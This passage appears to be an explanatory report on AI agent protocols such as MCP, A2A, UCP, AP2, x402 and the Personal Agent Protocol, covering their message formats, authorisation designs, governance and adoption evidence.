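| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three quarters of those who took a side wanted to form the group, but about the same share rejected its scope. The chairs sent the charter back to a mailing list for revision. Some critics wanted a much smaller set of basic functions. Stephen Farrell, who has long worked on security at the IETF, suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions between companies.

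The last row may be the most important, given how much working software has mattered to past protocols. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol's developers were removing sessions from their specification. One participant pointed out that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked what would persuade their communities to rebuild on a new IETF layer.

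## Which protocols now exist for AI agents, and what does each one do?

Between November 2024 and January 2026, companies published at least eight protocols that an agent might use when dealing with a business. Most of them do different jobs, and a single purchase, such as a kettle, could involve five of them. The closest rivals are UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which both cover the steps of a purchase.

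| Protocol | What it settles | Who started it | Who runs it now | Licence | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent uses a tool | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | MIT, moving to Apache 2.0 | 2026-07-28 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents hand over tasks | Google, April 2025 | Linux Foundation | Apache 2.0 | 1.0 |
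| Agentic Commerce Protocol | How a purchase proceeds | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe | Apache 2.0 | 2026-04-17 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | How a purchase proceeds | Google and Shopify, January 2026 | A council of ten companies | Apache 2.0 | 2026-08-25 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | What the customer has authorised | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 0.2 |
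| x402 | How a program pays for a web request | Coinbase, May 2025 | x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Apache 2.0 | 2 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether Visa has approved a shopping agent | Visa, October 2025 | Visa | Visa's own terms | First specification |
| Web Bot Auth | Which organisation runs a bot | Cloudflare, 2025 | An IETF working group | IETF's terms | Drafts |

### How an agent uses a tool

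MCP connects the AI application a person uses, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to outside tools and data. This application is called the *host*. For each outside system, the host runs a separate *client*, a component that exchanges messages only with that system. A host that connects to a shop, a calendar and a bank therefore runs three clients. Each client connects to a *server*, a program that offers tools such as "look up an order".

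Suppose Ada asks her assistant when her order will arrive:

1. The client sends the request `tools/list`. The shop's server replies with the name of each tool, a description in plain English and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives this list to the AI model along with Ada's question.
3. The model chooses the tool `get_order` and fills in the order number. It can't contact the server itself.
4. The host asks Ada for permission if necessary, and the client sends the call.
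5. The server looks up the order. The host passes the result to the model, which answers Ada.

The message in step 4 might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Authorization: Bearer ADAS-TOKEN
Mcp-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1234" },
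    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The token shows what Ada has allowed. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. Two of the headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so that equipment sharing out the traffic can read them without opening the message, as MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains. The server replies:

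```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Order 1234 arrives on Tuesday." }]
  }
}
```

MCP standardises the message format and lets each company define its own tools. One shop may offer `get_order` and another `track_parcel`, with different inputs. The same kind of variation made web APIs hard to combine, but with MCP a model reads the tool descriptions and works out which tool it needs.

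The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed how clients connect to servers. Before that, they began with a handshake and could then keep a session open. If a shop ran 20 copies of its server, it had to send every request in a session to the same copy or have the copies share their records. The new version removes both the handshake and the sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes the protocol version and the features that the client supports, so any copy can answer it. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns a label like `basket_17`, which the agent sends back as an ordinary input. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the release as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for companies that run many copies of a server.

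A server can also reply `input_required` when it needs more information. If Ada's new size costs $5 extra, the shop's server can return the question "Do you accept the higher price?", and the client repeats the original request with her answer attached.

If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new `id`. This does no harm when the client is looking up an order, but when it is buying a jacket, the server can't tell from the new `id` that the request is a repeat. The shop therefore has to design its tool to take an order key that stays the same on the second attempt.

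### Adding permissions to MCP

The first version of MCP had no authorisation rules for servers on the internet. Many early servers ran on the user's own computer and could read a password from its settings. The March 2025 version added OAuth, a standard for the kind of approval that open banking uses. The client's token is limited to the scopes, or named permissions, that Ada approves. But this version normally made the MCP server both issue and check tokens, which was awkward for a company that already had a login system.

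The next version separated the two jobs. According to the June Model Context Protocol (2025) change log, an MCP server only checks tokens, and it publishes a file that shows clients where to get them. Clients must also name the server they want a token for. Suppose Ada connects her assistant to a shop and to a malicious weather service. Without this rule, the weather service might obtain a token that also works at the shop and use it to read her orders. Because the rule makes the token name the weather service, the shop should refuse it.

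In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added a way to request permission scopes gradually (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An assistant can start with permission to read Ada's orders and request permission to change them only when she wants a different size.

The 2026 version requires clients to check which login server issued a code before exchanging it for a token, so that an attacker can't trick a client into sending the code to the wrong server. It also began to phase out automatic registration, in which a client signed up separately with each company's login server. Instead, the client's maker can publish one file describing the client and use the file's web address as the client's identifier everywhere. An agent can then connect to a shop that has no prior relationship with the agent's maker.

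Developers therefore had to follow four revisions in 16 months. Descope (2025), which sells login software, has had to update its guide to MCP authorisation for them and considers the July 2026 revision the most significant. That revision also introduced a policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which should make later changes easier to keep up with.

### How agents hand over tasks

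A tool usually takes a defined input and returns a result. A2A is for work that takes longer and may need a conversation. Suppose a hotel's purchasing agent wants a quote for 200 kettles. It first fetches the supplier's agent card from a fixed address on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A shortened card might read:

```
{
  "name": "Kettle quotes",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
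    "url": "https://supplier.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "description": "Prices and delivery dates for 50 or more kettles"
  }]
}
```

The card gives the agent's address, its skills and the kinds of login it accepts. The hotel's agent then sends a message in plain English, and the supplier's agent can answer immediately or open a *task* with its own identifier and a status:

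1. The task starts as `submitted` and changes to `working` while the supplier's agent checks its stock.
2. The supplier's agent doesn't know which plug the hotel needs, so it changes the status to `input-required` and asks.
3. The hotel's agent replies "British", and work resumes.
4. The status becomes `completed`, and the supplier's agent attaches the quote. A2A's term for such a result is an *artifact*.

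The task could also end as `failed`, `canceled` or `rejected`. If the job takes hours, the hotel's agent can check back later or ask for a notification. A task can't restart once it has ended, so a request for a cheaper kettle creates a new task, and a shared label links the two.

The hotel's agent has no access to the supplier's internal tools or reasoning. The supplier might use MCP to look up its stock, or have a person type the quote. Like FIPA's language for agents, A2A tracks requests and replies, but it doesn't require a formal ontology. A2A also doesn't define what a quote commits the supplier to, so the two companies still need to agree on that.

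### Buying a kettle through UCP

UCP gives different shops the same vocabulary for a purchase. The following sale uses UCP with AP2, and its first half resembles the flower-shop example in Google's *Under the Hood*.

1. *Finding the shop's rules.* Ada's agent fetches `https://kettles.example/.well-known/ucp`. This discovery file lists the shop's features, its payment methods and the public keys with which others can check its signatures.

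2. *Agreeing on features.* The agent's requests include the address of a similar file about the agent. The shop compares the two lists. If it supports checkout versions 2026-04-08 and 2026-08-25, and the agent supports 2026-01-23 and 2026-04-08, they use 2026-04-08. Had they shared no version, the shop would have reported `capabilities_incompatible`.

3. *Choosing a kettle.* The agent searches the catalogue and finds one for $40. UCP gives prices as whole numbers of cents, so the shop sends `4000`. This removes the dollars-or-cents confusion that can arise between two shops' own APIs.

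4. *Opening a checkout.* The agent sends the kettle's product number to `/checkout-sessions`, with a key that it makes up for this request. If the connection drops, it sends the same key again, and the shop returns the existing session instead of opening a second.

5. *Working out the total.* The agent adds Ada's address, a delivery option and a discount code, and the shop recalculates after each change:

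| Item | Cents |
|---|---|
| Kettle | 4000 |
| Discount of 10% | −400 |
| Delivery | 500 |
| Tax of 8% on the discounted kettle | 288 |
| Total | 4388 |

6. *Fixing the terms.* The session's status becomes `ready_for_complete`. Because both sides support AP2, the shop signs the terms with its private key, and neither side can fall back to a checkout without signatures.

7. *Getting Ada's approval.* Her phone shows the kettle, the shop and the price of $43.88. She approves with her fingerprint, which creates two signed records that AP2 calls mandates. The checkout mandate covers the terms of the sale, and the payment mandate covers the payment.

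8. *Paying.* The agent sends both mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the terms it signed, and passes the payment mandate to its payment company, which can check the amount before charging the card.

9. *Following the order.* The shop creates an order and notifies the agent when it sends the kettle, or if it makes a refund.

The signatures protect Ada from some problems. If an attacker changes the delivery address after step 7, the terms no longer match and the shop should refuse the order. If the shop tries to charge $60, the payment company can see that she agreed to $43.88. But if the agent described a plastic kettle as steel and Ada approved it without checking, the signatures would all be valid and would show only that she had approved the purchase.

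Ada can also sign limits in advance, such as "this kettle, if the price falls below $35 this week". The agent can then buy within those limits without asking again. "Any good kettle" would be much harder to enforce, since the payment company can compare prices but can't judge what she meant by "good".

UCP's documentation describes "permissionless onboarding", in which any agent with a published file can deal with any business without registering first. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol site, businesses may still add their own checks on platforms they know. In practice, several of the largest companies choose whom to let in. According to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*, trusted agents can complete a checkout, while other agents must send the customer to the shop's website to pay. Google offers its UCP checkout only to selected merchants. Its new UCP settings page for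 US merchants won't reach Canada and Australia until 2027, according to Rijo's *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (2026).

UCP also does not cover everything a customer might want. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) lists its features as of September, including catalogue search, baskets, checkout, order updates and account linking. None of them lets an agent ask for a different size after the sale. Two later, rival proposals, the Personal Agent Protocol and PACT, would let a customer's agent deal with a company more generally.

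### Smaller payments and simpler limits

A payment company can enforce a spending limit without AP2's mandates. In a Stripe conference demonstration, *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, an engineer created a token that one named seller could use to charge up to $25 within a month. The seller's $25 charge went through, and a second charge, for $50, failed. This is simpler than checking signed mandates, but Stripe designed the token to pass from one Stripe account to another. AP2 is more complicated partly because several unrelated companies must be able to check the same approval.

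x402 serves agents that buy data or computing instead of kettles. It uses status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago and which few sites ever used. Suppose an agent needs a weather record that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the record.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currency and an address for the money.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep it worth a dollar.
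4. It repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment, or has another company do so, and returns the record.

The agent doesn't need an account or subscription, which would be too much trouble to set up for a one-cent purchase. Stripe's version of the idea, the Machine Payments Protocol, also accepts ordinary payment methods. A Stripe engineer used it to buy a weather record for one cent on a test network. The payment unlocks the record but doesn't show that the data is good.

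### How an agent proves who runs it

Anyone can write a program that claims to come from OpenAI. Web Bot Auth lets a website check that claim, much as DKIM lets a mail server check an email's signature. OpenAI publishes a public key on its own site, and its agent signs each request. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so someone who steals it can't use it on another site or after it expires.

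A valid signature shows which company runs the agent, but not who the customer is or whether the company deserves trust. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature and adds a directory of agents that Visa has approved. Its signatures also distinguish browsing from paying, and the agent can pass on information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

Mastercard has a similar arrangement, in which payment networks certify agents and shops check signatures against a registry. Shops don't have to vet each agent maker, and an agent maker needs approval from a few networks instead of thousands of shops. The arrangement also lets the networks decide which new agents shops are likely to accept.

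The keys in UCP's discovery files can also serve as Web Bot Auth keys, so a shop that reads an agent's file gets both the agent's list of features and a way to check its signature.

### What became of checkout inside ChatGPT

The Agentic Commerce Protocol came out on 29 September 2025 with OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. Much as in UCP, the agent opens a checkout with the shop, updates it and completes it with a payment token, and the shop remains the seller. The main difference was that shops sent product lists to OpenAI and applied to take part, whereas a UCP shop publishes a discovery file for any agent to read.

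OpenAI planned to add Shopify merchants and baskets with several items. The Keyword reports that only around 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants ever went live. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Walmart found that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than when a link took them to its website. The two groups may have differed in products or shoppers, but a gap that large would discourage most retailers.

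On 24 March 2026, OpenAI admitted in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked flexibility, and said merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Walmart, for example, moved its customers to an app inside ChatGPT with its own payments and loyalty scheme. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners.

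The Agentic Commerce Protocol remains in use because it now serves another purpose. Merchants use it to send OpenAI their products, prices and promotions, so that ChatGPT can recommend the products. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had connected by March.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet. A customer adds a card, and her agent fills in the shop's ordinary checkout page. She then reviews the items and total and approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems.

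The shop therefore doesn't need UCP or the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but it does have to let the agent use its site. In its guide for merchants, OpenAI asks them to check that their firewalls accept requests signed with Web Bot Auth, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that United Airlines had just announced it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Shopify, by contrast, opened the checkout pages of all its eligible merchants in September to agents that use a browser, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026).

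### Mergers, foundations and newcomers

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before Google announced A2A. Both let agents built by different teams pass work to one another. At the end of August, IBM's team stopped developing its protocol and joined A2A, and IBM moved its agent platform to A2A. Few outside companies had built much on the IBM protocol in five months, so merging then was probably easier than it would have been a few years later.

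The sponsors of several other protocols have given up formal control. Google moved A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December, and OpenAI, which could have backed a rival, co-founded that foundation. Coinbase gave up control of x402 in April 2026, the same month Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance.

The founding members of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Tech Council were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. On 24 April, the project announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Together they fill ten of a possible 16 seats.

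Stripe is the most interesting of these because it had written the Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI only seven months earlier. It had already endorsed UCP when UCP launched, and in the conference talk its engineer sold two books using UCP rather than Stripe's own protocol. Supporting UCP makes commercial sense because Stripe earns money from processing payments whichever protocol carries the order. Target and Wayfair also support both protocols. They helped found UCP's council and send their products to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

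Companies keep proposing new protocols. Employees of Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote Agentic Resource Discovery, which appeared in the summer of 2026 and helps agents find services. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) also lists AGNTCY, which Cisco started, the Agent Network Protocol, and a proposal to move agents' traffic off HTTP. A Forrester analyst told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab". So far, mergers have mostly joined protocols that did the same job, while new protocols have tended to target jobs that had no settled standard.

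### What the adoption figures count

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Developers download a kit to build clients or servers, and their automated systems may download it again for every test. A company that runs 100 tests a day this way adds about 3,000 downloads a month without gaining a user. The growth shows that developers are building with MCP, but downloads don't measure how many people use what they build.

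The other protocols have less to report, and the figures measure different things:

| Protocol | Best available figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Over 400 million software downloads a month, July 2026 | How many people use it, and for what |
| A2A | Over 150 supporting organisations | How many tasks agents exchange between companies |
| UCP | 26 websites, September 2026 | How many shops agents can reach through Shopify |
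| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Seven large retailers sending product data, March 2026 | How many sales result |
| AP2 | Over 60 partners at launch | How many payments use mandates |
| x402 | Over 100 million payments by December 2025 | How many were tests, or payments between one owner's accounts |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | About a dozen companies advising Visa at launch | How many purchases use it |
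| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests from ChatGPT's agents, November 2026 | How many websites check the signatures |

Rijo's count of 26 websites can't include every shop on Shopify, whose UCP tools search products from all its merchants. An agent can therefore reach far more than 26 shops through UCP, although the merchants may not know they support it. On the agent side, Google was the first platform to go live with shops that use Salesforce's software, according to Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*. A shop that adopted UCP to reach many agents may for now be reaching mainly Google's.

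Partner lists are even weaker evidence. Amazon joined UCP's council in April 2026 but was still keeping other companies' shopping agents off its site in November. A company may join a council to influence the protocol or to find out what its competitors are planning.

Orders are better evidence, because someone has to pay for them. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify have grown fifteenfold. Without the starting number, this could mean a rise from 0.01% of orders to 0.15%. The figure also doesn't show which protocol, if any, carried the orders, since ChatGPT often sends shoppers to the shop's own website to pay. Jarboe also describes tests by the software-testing company QAwerk, which found that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

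## How does the Personal Agent Protocol connect a customer's agent to a business?

Without a shared protocol, a customer's agent usually either gets blocked by the shop or signs in with the customer's password, which lets it do anything she can, including changing her address or cancelling other orders. The Personal Agent Protocol website calls this "all or nothing" and argues that it can't last, because companies are working harder and harder to detect agents while agents work to avoid detection.

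The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, adds levels of access between these extremes. Its leaders are Sierra, which sells companies AI customer service agents, and Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. A hotel using the protocol might let any agent search for rooms, let an agent see a user's reservations once she has signed in, and require her approval to book a room.

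The hotel decides what to offer agents, and the customer decides how much of it her agent may use. If the hotel lets agents view and change reservations but she permits only viewing, her agent can look up her booking but not change it.

### Returning a jacket

In the website's main example, a customer tells her agent, Atlas, that her jacket keeps the rain out but isn't warm enough, and asks it to arrange a return. The jacket came from a fictional shop called Manzanita Supply. Under draft 0.1, the first published version, the return would go roughly as follows:

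1. *Finding the shop's rules.* Atlas fetches the discovery file at `/.well-known/poppy.json` on Manzanita's website. A shortened file might read:

```
{
  "protocol_version": "0.1",
  "agent": {
    "protocols": [{
      "type": "poppy",
      "endpoint": "https://manzanita.example/chat"
    }]
  },
  "auth": {
    "issuer": "https://login.manzanita.example",
    "direct": { "scopes": ["poppy:read", "poppy:write"] }
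  }
}
```

2. *Checking the sign-in server.* The `issuer` line gives the address of the server that handles sign-in. Atlas fetches a second file from that server, and checks that the server gives the same address for itself and includes Manzanita's domain in its list of websites.

3. *Starting as a guest.* Atlas opens a session without signing in. That is enough to check stock or ask about a returns policy, as poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of the protocol, explains. Atlas asks Manzanita's own agent about a return and whether the shop has anything warmer.

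4. *Signing in.* Manzanita's agent needs to see the order, so Atlas sends the customer to the shop's sign-in page. She signs in there through OAuth, and Atlas never sees her password.

5. *Choosing access.* She chooses whether Atlas may view her account, make changes, or both. A return needs both.

6. *Arranging the return.* The two agents continue the conversation they began in step 3. Manzanita's agent can now find the order, and Atlas can accept the return.

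The check in step 2 protects customers from a scam site whose discovery file names Manzanita's real sign-in server. Without the check, the customer would see the genuine sign-in page and might approve the request. Atlas stops before she reaches that page because the real server doesn't list the scam site among its domains.

A company without its own agent can offer an API, described with OpenAPI or provided through MCP, or let agents use its ordinary web pages. In the website's other examples, a customer whose internet keeps dropping reaches a person at the company, and a traveller's agent uses the airline's APIs, agent and website to deal with a delayed flight.

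The customer can also take over the conversation from her agent and write to the company directly. Both sides must indicate whether a person or an AI is speaking. The label helps an honest company, which might explain a refund differently to a machine, but it is only the sender's claim, like the From line of an early email.

The protocol handles the address, the customer's identity and her permission the same way at every company. Each company chooses its own API message format, so one shop may use `order_id` where another uses `orderNumber`. The agents also have to work out what the words mean. If "return" at Manzanita earns store credit instead of a refund, Atlas has to ask. FIPA's designers expected industries to write shared definitions, while Poppy relies on two language models to work out the meaning in conversation. Poppy's approach saves the industry years of committee work, but a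 misunderstanding could leave the customer with credit she didn't want.

### One session and its tokens

Atlas's session covers the conversation, any API calls and any pages it opens on Manzanita's website. For conversations and API calls, Atlas sends a session token, which is a short-lived signed string. On the website, Atlas's browser proves which session it belongs to, and Manzanita then sets its own cookie. Manzanita can therefore recognise the customer on each page and apply the permissions she chose.

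A question Atlas asked as a guest and a return it arranged after she signed in also count as one visit. The shop doesn't have to ask for the same details twice, and it gets a fuller record of what its customers want.

Signing in also gives Atlas lasting access, so it can check on the refund next week without asking her to sign in again. The customer or Manzanita can revoke this access at any time. If session tokens last ten minutes and she revokes access one minute after Atlas received one, Atlas can't get another, but the one it has may work for nine more minutes if the shop's servers check only its signature and expiry time. Shorter-lived tokens reduce that gap but make agents renew more often.

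Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes some of these protections in more detail. He works at Datalayer, a software company that released kits for both agents and businesses three days after draft 0.1 appeared. (The 0.11 is the version of Datalayer's software, not of the protocol.) In the Datalayer kits:

- *Tokens work only with a key.* The agent signs each request afresh with a private key, so a thief who copies the session token can't use it alone. MCP servers are an exception. There, anyone who holds the token can use it, but only at that one server.
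- *Long-term tokens change.* The token that gives lasting access is replaced at each renewal, so an old copy is of little use.
- *Companies can't compare customers by number.* The agent gives each company a different identifier for the same person. Two shops could still match her by email address if she uses the same one at both.
- *A repeated message counts once.* If the connection drops after Atlas sends a message, it can send the message again without starting a second return.

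The protocol also lets a company allow the agent to sign in with the user's email address and password. This seems to bring back the problem the protocol was meant to solve, but the company can limit what each kind of sign-in permits. For example, it might let an agent with a password view orders but require the company's own sign-in page for changes. Datalayer's software keeps the password away from the AI model, which might otherwise repeat it.

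An independent review of the kits found weaknesses that Datalayer then fixed. One was that nothing limited how many times someone could try to sign in this way. Another affected shops that run several copies of a server. Unless each copy knows which signed requests the others have accepted, a thief could record a request that one copy handled and send it to another. Datalayer still lists some security points as open.

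Its Python and TypeScript kits passed all 91 tests in each of the four combinations of agent and company. This shows that someone outside Sierra and Meta could build working software from the draft in days. It is weaker evidence that the draft is clear, because the same team wrote both kits and the IETF looks for independent implementations.

### From two permissions to named scopes

The protocol changed quickly. Sierra and Meta announced it on 6 October 2026, before publishing a specification. They released draft 0.1 on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November (14 November in the protocol's change log). Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in the first month. Companies testing the protocol on their websites, APIs and agents suggested many of the changes.

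Draft 0.1 had only two permissions, `poppy:read` and `poppy:write`, which were the same at every company. They were easy to understand but broad. A customer who wanted Atlas to return a jacket also had to let it make any other change the shop allowed agents to make.

Version 1.0 lets a company list narrower scopes in its discovery file and describe each one in plain English. 박 (2026), in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, reproduces an example from the specification, which includes these four:

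| Scope | What it allows | Does Atlas need it for the return? |
|---|---|---|
| `orders:read` | Seeing orders, returns and bookings | Yes |
| `orders:write` | Exchanging or returning items and changing bookings | Yes |
| `addresses` | Seeing and changing saved addresses | No |
| `poppy:browser-sign-in` | Using the website while signed in | Only if it uses the website |

The file also gives the agent hints about each scope. In the example, `orders:read` changes nothing, `orders:write` can make irreversible changes, and both involve personal data. An agent could use these hints to ask the customer to confirm a return but not an order lookup.

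With named scopes, an agent can no longer count on finding the same two names at every company, so it has to read each company's descriptions and decide what to request. The customer also has more to read, which could worsen the careless approvals that NIST warned about.

Even the narrower scopes cover kinds of action rather than particular actions, so if the customer has ordered a jacket, shoes and a tent, permission to return items applies to all three. The protocol's roadmap includes signed approvals, which could tie permission to one return. Datalayer's kits already include an extension with a similar purpose. With it, the shop might propose "return the jacket for an $80 refund", and the customer approves that exact proposal. If the shop changes the refund to $70, she has to approve again, and the shop can carry out each approved action only once.

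Version 1.0 also made it easier for companies to start with basic features and add others later. It gave them more ways to guide agents and receive feedback from them. It also added extensions, which let an industry add functions without changing the core protocol, and Sierra and Shopify wrote one for commerce. Payments tied to a customer's approval are still on the roadmap, as are push notifications. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Muse already pays with saved cards through Link, a Stripe service.

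### How many companies use it

With version 1.0, Sierra announced that the protocol was enabled for all Muse users and all Shopify merchants, and live with several partners. Shopify automatically publishes the discovery file for its merchants, and Muse checks for that file first on every site it visits.

These large numbers of shops and users come from two decisions. A shop owner who has never heard of Poppy counts as an adopter because Shopify turned it on. Lane makes the same point by referring to platforms in the title. Getting started this way takes little effort, since one change by Shopify reaches all its merchants, but the number of shops with a file is poor evidence of how many returns agents have arranged.

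The files were also out of date. On 17 November, four days after Sierra's announcement, PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and Mercury, which offers online banking. All four were publishing version 0.4 of the file, which is incompatible with version 1.0. An agent built only from the new specification could not have used any of these files.

The check covered only four files, and Shopify may have upgraded its shops since. It also doesn't contradict Sierra's announcement, because Muse could support both versions. But it shows that when a specification changes this quickly, a company could publish a file and an agent maker could follow the specification, and the two could still be unable to work together. The protocol went through four drafts and a 1.0 release in five weeks, which gave developers much less time to adjust than MCP's twelve-month notice period.

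Outside Shopify, the three companies that Sierra named as live partners had reached different stages:

| Company | What a customer's agent could do in November 2026 | Still planned or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Check balances, review and sort transactions, organise receipts, and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after the account's usual approvals | Not stated |
| Turkish Airlines | Look up fares, flight status and stopovers, find a booking by its number and surname, and look for business-class upgrades, which the customer approves before paying | Completing a purchase without leaving the conversation |
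| Synchrony | Nothing released | Helping agents find products that fit a customer's budget and Synchrony's financing |

Mercury's case is the most useful test of the design because a mistaken transfer is harder to undo than an order for the wrong jacket. Mercury relies on its existing approval rules as well as the agent's permissions. If a business requires a second person to approve large payments, that rule also applies to payments an agent requests.

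Sierra's list of more than 100 design partners is weaker evidence. The tracker poppy.md lists ten organisations at the launch, including Sierra and Meta. Sierra added 35 on 9 October and 60 in November, which would bring the total to 105. Synchrony shows that even a partner on the list of live users may still be exploring what to build.

The list does show which companies want a say in the protocol. OpenAI, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard joined in October, within days of the first announcement. Sierra notes that its co-founder Bret Taylor serves on OpenAI's board. As of 11 October, poppy.md found no mention of Anthropic, Google or Amazon, which have large agents or shops of their own. Dina reports that Stripe and Shopify are also in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, so joining one project has not ruled out joining another.

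### PACT, a rival from the same day

On 6 October, Decagon, which competes with Sierra in customer-service agents, also announced its own protocol, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT). It developed PACT with Instinct, one of Poppy's launch partners. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares the two protocols.

Both protocols address how a company can tell whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed. PACT covers cases where one agent contacts another. Poppy also covers a company's APIs and web pages, so a shop with no agent of its own can use it. A shop that already had a customer-service agent might have found either protocol sufficient for arranging returns.

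Supporting both Poppy and PACT would have meant extra work for companies and little extra benefit. By 11 October, Decagon had joined Poppy's working group, and PACT had become one of the group's inputs. poppy.md describes the two as no longer rivals "at least on paper". This happened much faster than IBM's merger of its agent protocol into A2A, which took about five months from launch. The difference may be that neither Poppy nor PACT had many users to move. The arrangement doesn't guarantee that Poppy will adopt PACT's ideas, and Decagon could return to its own protocol if Sierra, its competitor, ignored them.

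The tracker predicts that some of the other agent protocols will also merge or fall out of use. It describes Poppy and UCP as complementary, with Poppy handling the customer's permission and UCP the purchase, and predicts that retailers will need both. This division may change, because Poppy's commerce extension and planned payment features bring it closer to handling purchases. Poppy's method of connecting through a company's agent also overlaps with A2A.

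### Defaults, data and blame

On 9 October, Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology, welcomed an open standard in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* but warned businesses about its costs. He argued that companies seldom charge for an open standard itself and instead make money from what surrounds it, such as discovery, default permissions, customers' data and payments. He suggested that executives ask who sets the default terms, who governs the standard, whether uncertified agents can still reach the business, and what it will cost to be reachable.

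In the published design, no central company runs discovery, because each business publishes the file on its own website. The protocol doesn't require an agent to get a certificate from Sierra or Meta. Each business decides which agents to admit. An agent maker that many businesses refuse would have little recourse, but it would not depend on a single gatekeeper.

Default settings are a harder problem. Neely expects most customers to accept whatever the screen recommends. Suppose a shop's sign-in page has permission to make changes already ticked, and 90 of every 100 customers leave it that way. Those customers formally chose the access, but the shop's designers largely decided it. An agent maker has similar influence through the scopes it requests. Version 1.0's narrower scopes reduce the access a customer can grant by clicking carelessly, but they don't change who designs the screen.

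Neely also worries about whoever can see sessions at many businesses. Manzanita sees what Atlas does at Manzanita, but the maker of Atlas may see what its users ask for at every shop. The maker could learn which customers are in a hurry or willing to pay more, and use this to target advertising or charge higher prices. Giving each shop a different identifier for the same customer keeps shops from using it to combine their records, but it doesn't limit what the agent's maker knows. Muse naturally raises this concern, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

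A business could lose money even if nobody charges it a fee. Neely writes that if agents compare offers in seconds, brands, loyalty schemes and upselling matter less, and a shop may end up only fulfilling orders while the agent keeps the relationship with the customer. Shopping agents in general pose this risk. Refusing Poppy would not protect a shop whose competitors accept it, and an agent can compare public prices without any protocol.

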